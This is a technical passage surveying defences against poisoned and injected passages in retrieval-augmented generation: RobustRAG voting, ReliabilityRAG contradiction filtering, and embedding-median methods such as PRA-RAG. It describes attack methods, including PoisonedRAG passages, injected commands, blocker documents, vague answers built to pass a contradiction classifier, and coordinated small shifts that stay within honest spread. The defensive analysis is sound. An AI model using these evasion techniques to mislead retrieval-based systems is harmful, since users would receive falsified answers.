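The certification program drops the f lowest-ranked clean passages, which the poisoned ones would displace, and takes a majority vote among the other k − f. If the right answer leads every rival by more than f votes, it survives any attack of that size, as the bound for a plain vote showed. For the Arden bridge, the strongest attack is to back 1923:

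| f | Clean votes for 1932 | Clean votes for 1923 | Clean lead | Result when every poisoned passage says 1923 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1932 wins by 5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1932 wins by 5 to 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1923 wins by 5 to 4 |

The first two poisoned passages displace passages that name no year, which leaves the lead at 3. The third displaces one that names the correct year. The question therefore has a certificate for f = 1 and f = 2 but not for f = 3.

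An attacker who can rewrite existing pages, such as a wiki editor or the holder of a stolen account, is more dangerous than one who can only add pages. Each rewritten passage can remove a vote for the right answer and add one for a rival, so the lead must exceed 2f. One rewritten passage would leave 1932 ahead by four votes to three, and a second would put 1923 ahead by four to three. When Xiang and colleagues let the attacker rewrite one passage instead of adding one, the share of multiple-choice questions with a certificate fell from 71% to 59%. On short answers from Natural Questions, with the token method, it fell from 29% to 13%.

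### Certifying keywords and tokens

The keyword method needs a longer argument, because the attacker can change both the counts and the threshold. Let t be the number of poisoned passages that produce an answer other than "I don't know", which can be anything from 0 to f. If n of the remaining clean passages answer, the threshold becomes μ′ = min(α(n + t), β), and every keyword falls into one of three classes according to its count c among the clean answers:

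| Clean count | What the attacker can do | Arden bridge with t = 1, α = 0.3 and β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| c ≥ μ′ | Nothing, since the keyword always survives | 1932, with five votes |
| μ′ − t ≤ c < μ′ | Decide whether it survives | 1923, with two votes |
| c < μ′ − t | Nothing, since the keyword never survives | 1940, with no votes |

In this example, eight passages yield answers, so μ′ is 2.4. If the poisoned passage gives 1923, that year reaches three votes and joins 1932 on the list. If it gives anything else, 1932 is the only year on the list. The program asks the model the question with each possible list of keywords and certifies the question only if every answer contains 1932. When more than 15 keywords fall in the middle class, there are too many combinations to try, and the program treats the question as uncertified.

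A certified answer may still be unclear. These tests count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer anywhere, so a reply that mentioned both 1923 and 1932 would pass if either year was the reference answer.

For the token method, let A and B be the two highest totals among the clean passages. With η = 0, the setting for short answers, a token is safe only if A − B is greater than f, the same condition as for a vote. A higher η creates more cases. In one setting for biographies η is 4, and with f = 1 they are as follows:

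| Gap A − B | Token that the system may write |
|---|---|
| More than 5 | Only the leading token |
| More than 3, up to 5 | The leading token or the one from the model's memory, as the attacker prefers |
| More than 0, up to 3 | Only the one from the model's memory |

In general, the thresholds are η + f and the difference between η and f. If η is smaller than f, the attacker can insert their own token when the gap is small, and certification fails. Wherever the attacker has a choice, the program follows both branches, building a tree of possible answers, and the certificate is the lowest score among them.

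Raising η makes certification succeed more often, but more of the text then comes from the model's memory. That text is safe from poisoned passages, though it may be outdated or invented, and a reader can't tell it apart from text based on the passages.

### What an operator can check on a live question

Certification requires the reference answer and passages known to be clean, and an operator has neither for a live question. A certified accuracy of 71% therefore describes how a method and a model performed on a set of test questions. It is not a guarantee for any particular reply, and it applies to users' questions only to the extent that they resemble the test set.

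An operator can still check the votes that come in. Suppose that the leading answer has v₁ votes, the runner-up has v₂, and at most f of the passages are poisoned. In the worst case, all the poisoned passages voted for the leader. Without them it has at least v₁ − f votes, and no rival has more than v₂. So if

$$v_1 - v_2 > f,$$

the clean passages in the results favour the same answer. If the lead is f or less, the system can abstain, or show the user the competing answers with their sources.

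Passing this check doesn't make the answer true, since the clean passages may be wrong. It also doesn't prove that the answer would have won before the attack, because the displaced passages might all have supported the runner-up. A lead of more than 2f would prove that the answer would have won.

Suppose that the operator of the Arden bridge system assumes f = 2:

| Actual attack | Votes | Lead | What the system does |
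|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1932: 5, 1923: 2 | 3 | Answers 1932 |
| Two passages say 1940 | 1932: 5, 1923: 2, 1940: 2 | 3 | Answers 1932 |
| Two passages say 1923 | 1932: 5, 1923: 4 | 1 | Abstains |
| Five passages say 1923 | 1923: 6, 1932: 3 | 3 | Answers 1923 |

In the third case, the system withholds a correct answer because a successful attack could also produce a five-to-four vote. In the fourth, it gives a wrong answer with apparent confidence. The check is reliable only if the estimate of f is accurate.

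If the system can abstain, an attacker can also try to make it abstain. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier attack that uses a single "blocker" document to make a RAG system refuse to answer. When each passage is answered separately, a blocker can only turn its own answer into "I don't know". A poisoned passage that supports the runner-up does more harm because it shrinks the lead. The system is guaranteed to answer under attack only if the right answer leads by more than 2f among the clean passages. If those are unanimous, this requires k > 3f, so ten passages can tolerate three poisoned ones instead of four. The Byzantine generals problem without signatures has the same limit, but for a different reason.

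### Results with one poisoned passage in ten

Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten Google results for each question and assumed that one was poisoned. They used 100 questions from each question set and 50 biographies. With Llama 2 7B, majority voting for the multiple-choice questions and keywords for the rest, the scores were:

| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
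|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, recent news | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, recent news | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, scored out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Across Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple choice and 26% to 38% on short answers. With 100 questions, each of these percentages has a margin of error of nine or ten points. The biography scores are less reliable because another language model graded the biographies. For some settings of the token method, the certified score is also based on a random sample of 100 possible answers, so it is an estimate rather than a proof.

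RobustRAG does much better against actual attacks than its certificates guarantee. Prompt injection and the PoisonedRAG method succeeded against the undefended systems on 37% to 97% of the short-answer questions, and against RobustRAG on at most 15%. Mistral with keywords answered 72% of the news questions correctly under attack, although only 38% had a certificate. Neither attack was designed to defeat RobustRAG, so an adaptive attacker could probably push accuracy below 72%, but no attack of that size can push it below 38%.

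Protection declines as f grows. With three poisoned passages in ten, more than half of the multiple-choice questions still had a certificate. With five in ten, certified accuracy on short answers was zero. Retrieving more passages raised both clean and certified accuracy, though the gains shrank beyond ten because lower-ranked results added less new information.

Ten calls take less than ten times as long as one, because each handles only a tenth of the text and the calls can run in parallel. Xiang and colleagues measured 1.16 to 3.65 times the latency of an undefended system. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2.4 to 3.6 seconds per question compared with half a second, or five to seven times as long. Timing the method on the hardware that will run it would show what delay to expect.

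### Later tests by other groups

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, retested the keyword method on newer models. Three of them had also worked on RobustRAG, so it is unlikely that they set it up badly. With no attack, the scores without and with the defence were:

| Model | News questions | Natural Questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 64 → 56 | 56.2 → 46.4 | 72.9 → 58.6 |
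| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 → 65 | 58.4 → 51.4 | 72.6 → 56.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 → 71 | 66.6 → 60.4 | 81.0 → 61.2 |

The defence lowered accuracy in eight of the nine comparisons. In the original tests, Llama 2 and Mistral lost little or no accuracy on short answers with the keyword method. GPT-3.5 lost about as much as the models in the retest, falling from 65.4% to 56.4% on the news questions and from 58.8% to 54.2% on Natural Questions. In the retest, the loss was largest for biographies. A biography contains dozens of facts, many of which appear in only one or two passages, and a threshold on keyword counts removes them along with the attacker's claims.

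Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely an attack is. When Shen and colleagues put an injected command in the tenth passage, the undefended GPT-4o-mini system's biography score fell from 81.0 to 9.8, while RobustRAG's stayed at about 61. If that were the only kind of attack, the defence would raise the average score only if more than about 28% of requests were attacked. Few systems are attacked that often, so an operator would need another reason to accept the loss, such as the risk that a single planted biography could do serious harm.

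Several poisoned passages are a harder test. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, planted three or five PoisonedRAG passages among ten and measured attack success on three question sets:

| Model and number of poisoned passages | No defence | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, three | 68–74% | 20–33% |
| Llama 2 13B, five | 77–87% | 62–76% |
| GPT-4o, three | 22–32% | 24–30% |
| GPT-4o, five | 23–40% | 30–37% |

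The defence helped the older model a great deal against three poisoned passages and only a little against five, as the bounds suggest. It made almost no difference on GPT-4o, which already resisted most of the attacks when it read all the passages together, so reading them separately could help less. If the test kept β at 3, the three poisoned passages could also get their keyword past the filter every time, and a plain vote might have done better.

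*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) reports a more favourable result for the keyword method, with an average attack success rate of 3.97%. The version tested there uses a safer threshold, keeping only keywords whose count exceeds the number of passages that might be poisoned. But if no keyword passes, it uses all of them, so the attacker's keywords return on the questions where clean support is weakest. Having the system abstain in that case would preserve the threshold's protection.

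GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024, are the strongest models in these tests of RobustRAG. Jiao and colleagues also ran GPT-5, but only with their own defence. The counting argument holds for any model. A better model should extract correct answers from more of the clean passages, which raises the margin, but it may also resist more attacks without any defence. Builders therefore have to measure the benefit of the defence again for each new model, against an undefended system.

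### Larger groups

Reading passages in groups helps the model when one passage explains another. On the news questions, the token method lowered Mistral's clean accuracy from 69% to 62%, and groups of three removed that loss. But ten passages make only four groups, three with three passages each and one with a single passage. Two poisoned passages in different groups then control two of the four votes, enough for a tie even if every clean passage agrees.

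Grouping also makes rank matter. Suppose that one poisoned passage saying 1923 reaches the top of the Arden bridge results. It shifts every clean passage down by one place, and the groups become:

| Group | Passages | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | poisoned, 1932, 1932 | 1923, if the model follows the poisoned passage |
| 2 | 1923, 1932, no year | Either year |
| 3 | 1932, 1923, 1932 | 1932 |
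| 4 | no year | None |

If the second group also answers 1923, the wrong year wins by two votes to one. Reading the same passages one at a time would have withstood two poisoned passages. To certify a grouped system, the program has to check every arrangement of the poisoned passages, which means 45 cases when two of ten passages are poisoned. Grouping makes sense when f is at most 1 and single passages are often too short to understand.

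### Answers in different words

Differences in wording tend to favour the attacker, because honest writers phrase the same fact differently, while an attacker can make every poisoned passage use the same phrase. Suppose three correct passages yield "1932", two correct passages yield "May 1932", and two poisoned passages yield "1923". A program that compares whole answers counts "1932" and "May 1932" separately, so a third poisoned passage would be enough for a tie.

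Keywords solve this case because both phrases contain "1932", but they do not help when two answers use different names for the same mountain. A builder can avoid much of the problem by asking for answers in a fixed format that a simple program can compare, such as a four-digit year or an entry from a list of known names.

Asking a language model to group the answers by meaning is more flexible but risky. If the model reads all the answers in one prompt, the passages are no longer isolated from one another, and a poisoned answer may contain an instruction to count it with the majority. If the model compares the answers two at a time, a poisoned answer can affect only the comparisons that include it. Defences based on contradiction graphs use such pairwise comparisons.

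### Questions that need several passages

Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. Many questions require facts from more than one, and isolation prevents the model from combining them. Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, gives an example from HotpotQA, a question about what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. One passage says that Shirley Temple played the part, and another describes Temple's career. Neither is enough alone, because the first doesn't give her government position and the second doesn't connect her to the role. If both calls produce "I don't know", a single poisoned passage that states a complete false answer wins by one vote to none.

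Kumar measured how well a program could recognise useful passages by judging them one at a time, but did not test voting. On questions that one passage answers, the program had a 0.927 chance of scoring a useful passage above a useless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On three sets of multi-step questions, the chance was 0.643, 0.523 and 0.560. Filtering out the passages that failed this check made answers worse, and the harm was greater for more capable models.

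Quan and colleagues retested RobustRAG and found a similar weakness in the vote itself. With one PoisonedRAG passage in ten, the attack succeeded on 23% to 34% of HotpotQA questions, depending on the model, compared with 6% to 18% on Natural Questions and 3% to 13% on MS-MARCO. The defence also lowered clean accuracy on HotpotQA from 71–76% to 55–57%. The attack hardly reduced accuracy further. With Mistral 7B, RobustRAG answered 57% of the questions correctly with or without the poisoned passage, although the attacker's answer appeared for 30%. This suggests that the poisoned passage mostly supplied answers to questions on which answering from isolated passages had already failed. The live check would catch many of these cases, because a lone vote does not exceed f = 1.

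Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and voting on each. The system would first ask who played Corliss Archer, and then which government position Shirley Temple held. Kumar's results support the idea when the sub-questions are good. For the later steps of multi-step questions, judging passages against the original question gave a score of 0.546. Using the sub-questions that came with the test set raised it to 0.840. The score was only 0.637 when a small language model wrote the sub-questions after seeing the top passage, and 0.533 when it wrote them without seeing any passage.

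Each sub-question needs its own estimate of f and its own margin, because the attacker can target the weakest one. If an attack causes the wrong actress to win the first vote, the second vote may be sound but concern the wrong person. If each of three steps has an independent 90% chance of surviving an attack, the whole answer survives only 73% of the time. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) splits questions this way and reuses the answers to repeated sub-questions. Reuse saves work, but one successful attack could spoil the answers to many later questions, so a system should store an answer only if its vote passed the live check.

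## Keep the largest set of passages that do not contradict one another

Voting on separate answers limits each poisoned passage's influence, but it discards most of the text. Shen and colleagues' defence, ReliabilityRAG, uses the separate answers only to select which passages to trust. The model then answers from the full text of all the trusted passages.

### How the filter works

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone. Passages that produce "I don't know" drop out.
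2. A contradiction classifier compares every pair of answers. This is a small language model that reads two pieces of text and estimates how likely they are to contradict each other. The program treats a pair as contradictory if the probability is above 0.5.
3. The program draws a graph with one point for each passage and a line between every contradictory pair.
4. It finds the largest set of points with no lines between them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the highest-ranked passages, comparing the top member of each set first.
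5. The model answers the question from the passages in that set, all in one prompt.

Comparing meanings instead of exact words solves part of the wording problem. In an example from Shen and colleagues' slides, two sources name the best-selling phone as "iPhone 14" and a third says only "iPhone". The classifier finds no contradiction among these three, so they form a larger set than the two sources that say "fakePhone".

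Ten passages can form only 1,024 sets, so the search took less than a millisecond. With Mistral 7B, the median time per question was 0.61 seconds, compared with 0.17 without a defence. Generating the separate answers took 0.27 seconds, and the comparisons took 0.03.

Suppose that two poisoned passages giving 1923 take ranks 9 and 10 in the Arden bridge results. Passage 5 names no year, so it drops out. Every passage that gives 1932 contradicts every passage that gives 1923. A third poisoned passage, at rank 8, pushes out a correct one:

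| Poisoned passages | Ranks giving 1932 | Ranks giving 1923 | Set that the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, at ranks 9 and 10 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3, 7, 9, 10 | 1932, by five to four |
| Three, at ranks 8, 9 and 10 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 3, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1923, by five to four |

A plain vote gives the same results, because the largest consistent set here is the largest group of matching answers. But the filter also removes every passage outside that set. With three poisoned passages, the model that writes the final answer receives five passages giving 1923 and no sign of disagreement. The two top-ranked passages both give 1932, but the filter still drops them because it uses rank only to break ties.

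With two poisoned passages, a single classifier error can create a tie. If the classifier wrongly marked two passages giving 1932 as contradictory, the 1932 set would shrink to four passages, the same size as the 1923 set. The program would then choose the set containing the top-ranked passage, which gives 1932. If the poisoned passages had ranked first and second, the same error would have made 1923 the answer.

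### What the theorems guarantee

In this theorem, k counts only the passages that answer the question, and f of those are poisoned. If the classifier makes no mistakes and the clean passages all agree, the largest consistent set is exactly the set of clean passages whenever f is less than k/2. The clean passages form a consistent set of size k − f. Any consistent set that includes a poisoned passage must leave out every clean one, so it has at most f members, which is fewer than k − f.

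Clean passages can disagree even when all of them are right. If the passages retrieved for "When was Michael Jordan born?" describe two men with that name, the filter would keep the passages about one and discard those about the other. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could look for several large sets, then present each answer or ask the user which man they meant.

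Real classifiers make two kinds of mistake that matter here. Let ε₁ be the rate at which the classifier sees a contradiction between two clean answers, and ε₂ the rate at which it misses one between a clean answer and a poisoned one. With m = k − f clean passages and f at most k/5, the theorem for imperfect classifiers requires

$$\varepsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m} \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

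where e is about 2.718, μ is a number between 0 and 1/2, and δ is a small positive number. If both conditions hold and k is large enough, the chance that a poisoned passage gets into the largest set shrinks exponentially as k grows.

In the proof, μ is the share of clean passages that the defence can tolerate losing. Each false contradiction removes at most one passage from the clean set, so if there are at most μm false contradictions, at least (1 − μ)m clean passages remain in it. A single poisoned passage could join a set that large only if the classifier missed its contradictions with all (1 − μ)m − 1 clean passages in the set. A larger μ therefore allows more false contradictions but fewer missed ones.

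### Do the conditions hold for ten passages?

With ten passages, two of them poisoned, m is 8. Taking δ close to zero, which gives the loosest limits, the conditions are:

| μ | False contradictions must stay below | Missed contradictions must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0.5 | 6.25% | about 14% |
| 0.25 | about 3.1% | about 23% |
| 0.1 | 1.25% | about 29% |

The classifier that Shen and colleagues used has a reported accuracy of about 91% on ordinary pairs of sentences and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. If it wrongly marked 9% of compatible pairs as contradictions and missed 30% of real contradictions, it would fail both conditions in every row.

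But benchmark accuracy is only a rough guide to these rates. The classifier chooses among contradiction, agreement and neither, and confusing the last two lowers its accuracy but does no harm here. The benchmark pairs are sentences, whereas the model is prompted to answer short questions "with only keywords", so the classifier may have to compare just "1932" with "1923". Also, nobody wrote the difficult benchmark pairs to defeat this filter. A builder should measure both rates on answers drawn from the real collection, with some planted false ones.

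Kumar and Sahaym (2026) note in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that the ReliabilityRAG evaluation does not report how often the filter removes clean passages. Their own version of the filter removed 19% to 53% of the clean passages, depending on the test, and missed 79% to 100% of the poisoned ones. These tests were outside the theorem's limits, since about half of the ten candidates were poisoned, and they appear to have compared whole passages instead of short answers. They still show how the method fails when five poisoned passages make the same claim. Those passages can form the largest consistent set, and the filter then keeps them and throws out the clean ones.

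Even a classifier that met the conditions would not give a guarantee at k = 10. The proof adds up the probabilities of two kinds of failure. Its bound on one of them, too many false contradictions, is

$$e^{-\mu(m-1)/6},$$

which is at least 56% when m is 8. Another step in the proof needs k to be about 15 or more, even with μ at 0.25.

Retrieving more passages makes the limit on false contradictions stricter. At k = 50 and f = 10, there are 40 clean passages, and ε₁ must be below 1.25% even with μ close to 0.5. Going from 8 clean passages to 40 raises the number of pairs from 28 to 780, so the same error rate produces far more false contradictions per passage. The theorem thus requires both a long list and a classifier that almost never reports a false contradiction.

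Simulations suggest that the method works better on short lists than the proof guarantees. Shen and colleagues generated 5,000 random graphs with 5% false contradictions and either 20% or 40% missed ones. The chance that a poisoned passage got into a largest set stayed near zero with up to about three poisoned passages in a list of ten, or seven in a list of twenty.

Both the proof and the simulations treat the classifier's errors as independent. An attacker who finds a wording that the classifier misreads can use it in every poisoned passage, and the classifier may then miss most of the contradictions.

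### Sampling from a long list

Fifty passages can form about 10¹⁵ sets, too many to check. For long lists, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two passages each. The model answers from each sample, and the program applies the contradiction filter to the 20 answers. Each rank has 90% of the weight of the one above, so higher-ranked passages are more likely to be sampled.

Let s be the attacker's share of the total weight. Both passages in a sample are clean with probability (1 − s)², so clean samples can be expected to form a majority only if

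$$(1-s)^2 > \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{or}\quad s < 1 - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.29.$$

With s = 0.1, about 81% of samples are clean on average, and the chance that fewer than half of the 20 are clean is at most 2.1%. Shen and colleagues conclude that the system is robust in this case with about 98% probability.

That figure assumes that the filter tolerates any minority of bad samples, which only the perfect-classifier theorem guarantees. If the filter tolerates only one bad sample in five, s must be below about 0.11. Even at s = 0.1, the same formula then gives a failure bound of 99.6%, which is too high to be useful.

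The ranks of the poisoned passages matter far more than their number. The top passage has 10% of the weight. The top four have 35%, so poisoning them is enough to make most samples bad. An attacker who poisoned the 38 lowest-ranked of the 50 passages would have less than 29%.

### Accuracy with one poisoned passage

Shen and colleagues tested the filter on 100 news questions, 500 from Natural Questions and 50 biographies. With GPT-4o-mini, ten passages and one false passage at the top or bottom of the list, the scores were:

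| Task and attack | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, no attack | 77 | 71 | 76 |
| News, rank 1 | 45 | 67 | 70 |
| News, rank 10 | 55 | 68 | 76 |
| Natural Questions, no attack | 66.6 | 60.4 | 66.0 |
| Natural Questions, rank 1 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| Natural Questions, rank 10 | 63.6 | 58.8 | 65.8 |
| Biographies, no attack | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Biographies, rank 1 | 75.2 | 60.9 | 79.3 |
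| Biographies, rank 10 | 72.9 | 64.8 | 79.9 |

The filter barely reduces answer quality when there is no attack, and the biographies keep their detail because the model writes them from whole passages. Its margins over RobustRAG on the news questions are within sampling error.

The sampling version is more sensitive to the poisoned passage's rank. With 50 passages, GPT-4o-mini answered 77% of the news questions correctly without an attack, 64% with a false passage at rank 1, and 76% with one at rank 50. With Mistral 7B, an injected command succeeded on about 22% of the news questions at rank 1 and about 1% at rank 50. The rate at rank 1 was higher than RobustRAG's.

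An outside test on a newer model gave similar results. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek to answer the news questions from ten passages. A false passage at rank 1 succeeded 14% of the time against ReliabilityRAG, 13% against RobustRAG and 57% with no defence. ReliabilityRAG answered 70% of the questions correctly under this attack, and RobustRAG 62%.

Chen and colleagues also tested 500 questions whose right answers change over time. Each new batch of search results went above the old ones, so an attacker who kept reaching rank 1 stayed at the top while outdated clean passages accumulated below. In this setting, an injected command succeeded 43% of the time against ReliabilityRAG and 19% against RobustRAG. False passages succeeded less often against ReliabilityRAG (28%) than against RobustRAG (34%).

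Their own defence, RADAR, held both attacks to about 18%. It scores how strongly the answers agree as well as whether they conflict, and it stores its previous answer. It divides the passages into kept and rejected groups with the lowest total penalty, rather than searching for the largest consistent set. A standard algorithm can find this division quickly, even for long lists.

Some of the protection in the single-passage tests does not come from the classifier. Shen and colleagues reversed each contradiction result with a probability of one half, which made the results random. With Mistral 7B and an injected command at rank 10, accuracy on the news questions was still 51%, compared with 60% for the working filter and 12% with no defence. Filtering with a random graph still removes some passages, so it will often drop a lone poisoned one by chance. Tests with several poisoned passages are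 a better measure of the classifier.

### The test with 40% of passages poisoned

Shen and colleagues also used Mistral 7B to test attacks that put injected commands in up to four of ten passages, or up to 20 of 50. With four of ten passages poisoned, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the news questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. With 50 passages, the sampling version of ReliabilityRAG lost accuracy more slowly than RobustRAG as the number of poisoned passages rose.

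This test was easier than a real attack on the same scale, partly because the researchers replaced every passage that lacked the right answer with a reworded copy of one that had it. In the original search results, only 19% to 31% of passages contained the answer, depending on the question set. Four poisoned passages in ten would therefore have outnumbered the correct ones on many questions, but in the cleaned data the other six were all correct.

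The poisoned passages also took only the lowest ranks. In the sampling version, the bottom 20 of 50 ranks have about 3.7% of the weight, so about 93% of samples would contain no poisoned passages. The test shows that the method can ignore many badly ranked passages when every other passage is right. It gives little evidence about whether the method can withstand an attacker who controls 40% of the weight.

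### Poisoned passages that pass the filter

The filter checks only a passage's short answer, but the model then receives the whole text. A poisoned passage that gets through can therefore influence the final answer as it would in an undefended system.

Shen and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that uses vague answers. If the right answer is A, the injected command tells the model to answer "A or B", which the classifier rarely treats as contradicting A. When they tested it on the sampling version with the command at rank 1, the poisoned passage reached the final prompt for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose A when other passages supported it.

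The 61% figure is more worrying because that attack was not designed to deceive the classifier. A sample that pairs a poisoned passage with a clean one can still produce the right answer and pass the filter, which puts the poisoned passage in the final prompt.

A passage could also lead the model to different answers in the two stages. Shen and colleagues describe a command that tells the model to answer correctly when given only one document and incorrectly otherwise. They consider this impractical because a successful attack must eventually contradict the clean passages. But the contradiction appears only after the check, so their argument does not rule out the attack.

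A builder can close this gap by writing the final answer from the approved short answers, as RADAR does when it tracks a question over time. This loses little when the answer is a year or a name, but a biography would lose much of the detail that makes the filter attractive.

### Whether to trust search rank

Shen and colleagues argue that because search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades, an attacker will find it much harder to rank first than fiftieth. A defence that ignores rank loses this protection. Xiang and colleagues avoid relying on rank or timestamps in the RobustRAG paper because both are "susceptible to manipulation".

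Which view is right depends on what the rank measures. A web search engine's ranking is harder to manipulate than one based only on embeddings. Weighting passages by an embedding-based rank would have given the PoisonedRAG attacker extra votes.

The ReliabilityRAG experiments do not settle the dispute, because the researchers placed each poisoned passage at a chosen rank and did not measure how hard that rank was to reach. They also re-ranked Google's snippets by their text with a separate model, because many of the snippets were cut short. A developer who copies that step loses much of the search engine's protection against manipulation, which was the reason for trusting rank.

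Using rank only to break ties limits the harm it can do, and a cautious system can decline to answer if two sets are equally large. In the sampling version, rank determines how much influence each passage has. If all passages have equal weight, s equals f/k, so clean samples would be the expected majority with up to 14 poisoned passages in 50, wherever those 14 ranked. If the collection records something harder to fake than rank, such as the author of a company document, the builder can base the weights on that.

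## Take a median or trimmed mean of passage embeddings

Voting and contradiction filtering both need a language model to answer from every passage. A retrieval system already has an embedding for each passage, so a builder may hope to skip those calls by applying robust statistics to the embeddings. If most passages are clean and the clean embeddings lie close together, the geometric median or a trimmed mean should land among them, and a poisoned passage should stand out as an outlier.

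The resulting centre is a list of numbers rather than text, so the system still has to derive an answer from it. It can feed the numbers to the language model in place of the passages, as the defence PRA-RAG does, or have the model read the passages nearest the centre, as the defence RAGSentinel does. Either way, the method can work only if the distance between two embeddings reflects whether their passages agree on the answer.

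### Embeddings mostly measure topic and wording

Suppose one passage reads "The Arden bridge opened in 1932 after four years of work" and another is the same except that it gives 1923. They contradict each other, but their embeddings will be nearly identical. A passage about the bridge's tolls that mentions the 1932 opening agrees with the first passage, but its embedding will be much farther from the first passage's.

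*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) measured how little a false figure moves an embedding, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Across 174 pairs of government-style passages that differed in one figure, the mean similarity was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. For 100 pairs made from real US tax authority publications, the mean was 0.9996 and the lowest was 0.9974.

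A similarity of 0.9996 corresponds to an angle of about 1.6 degrees. In Lee and Kim's test of filters for reworded passages, about 88% of honest pairs on the same topic had a similarity below 0.90, which corresponds to an angle of more than 25 degrees. The two tests used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that honest passages on the same topic usually differ from one another far more than a true passage differs from a falsified copy.

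The size of the lie makes no difference either. In Patil's test, changes of less than 1% moved the embedding as far on average as changes of more than 100%. Raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left a similarity of 0.9998. Many embedding models average the vectors of all n tokens in a passage. If a change affects t of those vectors, and none of them moves by more than B, the average moves by at most

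$$\frac{t}{n}B.$$

In a passage of 100 tokens, changing one token's vector therefore moves the embedding by at most 1% of B. This doesn't quite prove that changing one figure has a small effect, because in a transformer every token's vector depends on the other tokens, so changing the figure slightly alters all of them. But the measurements show that the embedding moves only a little.

Changing a year may alter a passage's embedding more than changing a sum of money. In a small test on artificial passages, a filter based only on embeddings caught 79% of the attacks that replaced 2025 with 2024 and gave outdated figures, but none of those that changed an amount by one dollar.

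### A promise that bounded vectors make nearly empty

A minority of bad points cannot move the geometric median arbitrarily far. But systems usually scale embeddings to length 1, so no two are more than 2 apart, and the ordinary mean cannot move arbitrarily far either. If an attacker replaces one of ten such embeddings, the mean moves by at most 0.2.

The attacker only has to move the centre far enough to change the answer. In the tests on real tax passages, falsifying a figure moved the embedding by only about 0.03 on average. A true passage and a false one can therefore differ by much less than any of these limits.

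### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

Robust averages have a related weakness even in distributed learning, which many of them were designed for. Early defences assumed that harmful updates would lie far from honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) defeated these defences by having every corrupted machine shift every coordinate slightly in a harmful direction.

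The attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values on each coordinate and submits μ + zσ. The trick is to choose z so that a few honest machines probably lie even farther out, which makes the corrupted value the median. With n machines, m of them corrupted, the attacker needs

$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2}+1 \right\rfloor - m$$

honest machines on the far side, and takes the largest z for which Φ(z) is below (n − s)/n, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 24 corrupted machines out of 50, s is 2 and z is 1.75. The same formula for ten inputs, four of them corrupted, gives z = 0.84.

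An attacker can apply this small shift to all 768 coordinates of an embedding without making it look suspicious. The corrupted vector is 0.84 × √768, or about 23 standard deviations, from the honest mean. If the coordinates vary independently, a typical honest vector is about 28 standard deviations away. A rule that discards the points farthest from the centre would therefore tend to discard honest vectors first.

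Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on a model that learned to recognise objects in small photographs. A fifth of the machines were corrupted and shifted each value by one standard deviation. Without an attack the model reached 59.6% accuracy, and the table gives the share of that accuracy it lost:

| Rule | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
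| Krum | 66% |

The plain average did best because the honest majority diluted the shift, though a cruder attack with huge values would ruin it.

During training, a small bias in the same direction adds up over many rounds, and *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) uses this to detect corrupted machines. By the hundredth round of one experiment, the accumulated updates of any two honest machines were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, while those of an honest and a corrupted machine were at least 12.5 apart. A RAG system answers a question in only one round, and a page planted for that question has no earlier record, so the defender can't accumulate evidence in this way.

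An attacker on a RAG system faces an extra difficulty because they cannot set an embedding's coordinates directly and must find a text that produces them. But they can easily create such a text by copying an honest passage and changing the year.

### PRA-RAG: the smallest ball around most subsets

Tan and colleagues' defence, PRA-RAG, looks for a centre among groups of passages instead of single ones. By default it retrieves eight passages and proceeds as follows:

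1. It lists every subset of three passages, which makes 56 subsets.
2. For each subset, it joins the three embeddings end to end, in order of rank, into one long vector.
3. It measures the angle between every two of these vectors.
4. For each subset, it finds the smallest ball centred there that holds more than half of all the subsets. It chooses the subset with the smallest such ball.
5. It averages the embeddings of the three passages in the chosen subset and gives the average to the language model.

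Models such as GPT-5-mini accept only text, so for them a smaller model first turns the average back into words.

The average could help an attacker because it gives more weight to passages closer to the question, and attackers write their passages to be close to it. The joining step could also help, because it makes the result depend on rank. The subsets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} share two passages, but the program compares passage 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4, so it finds no identical parts.

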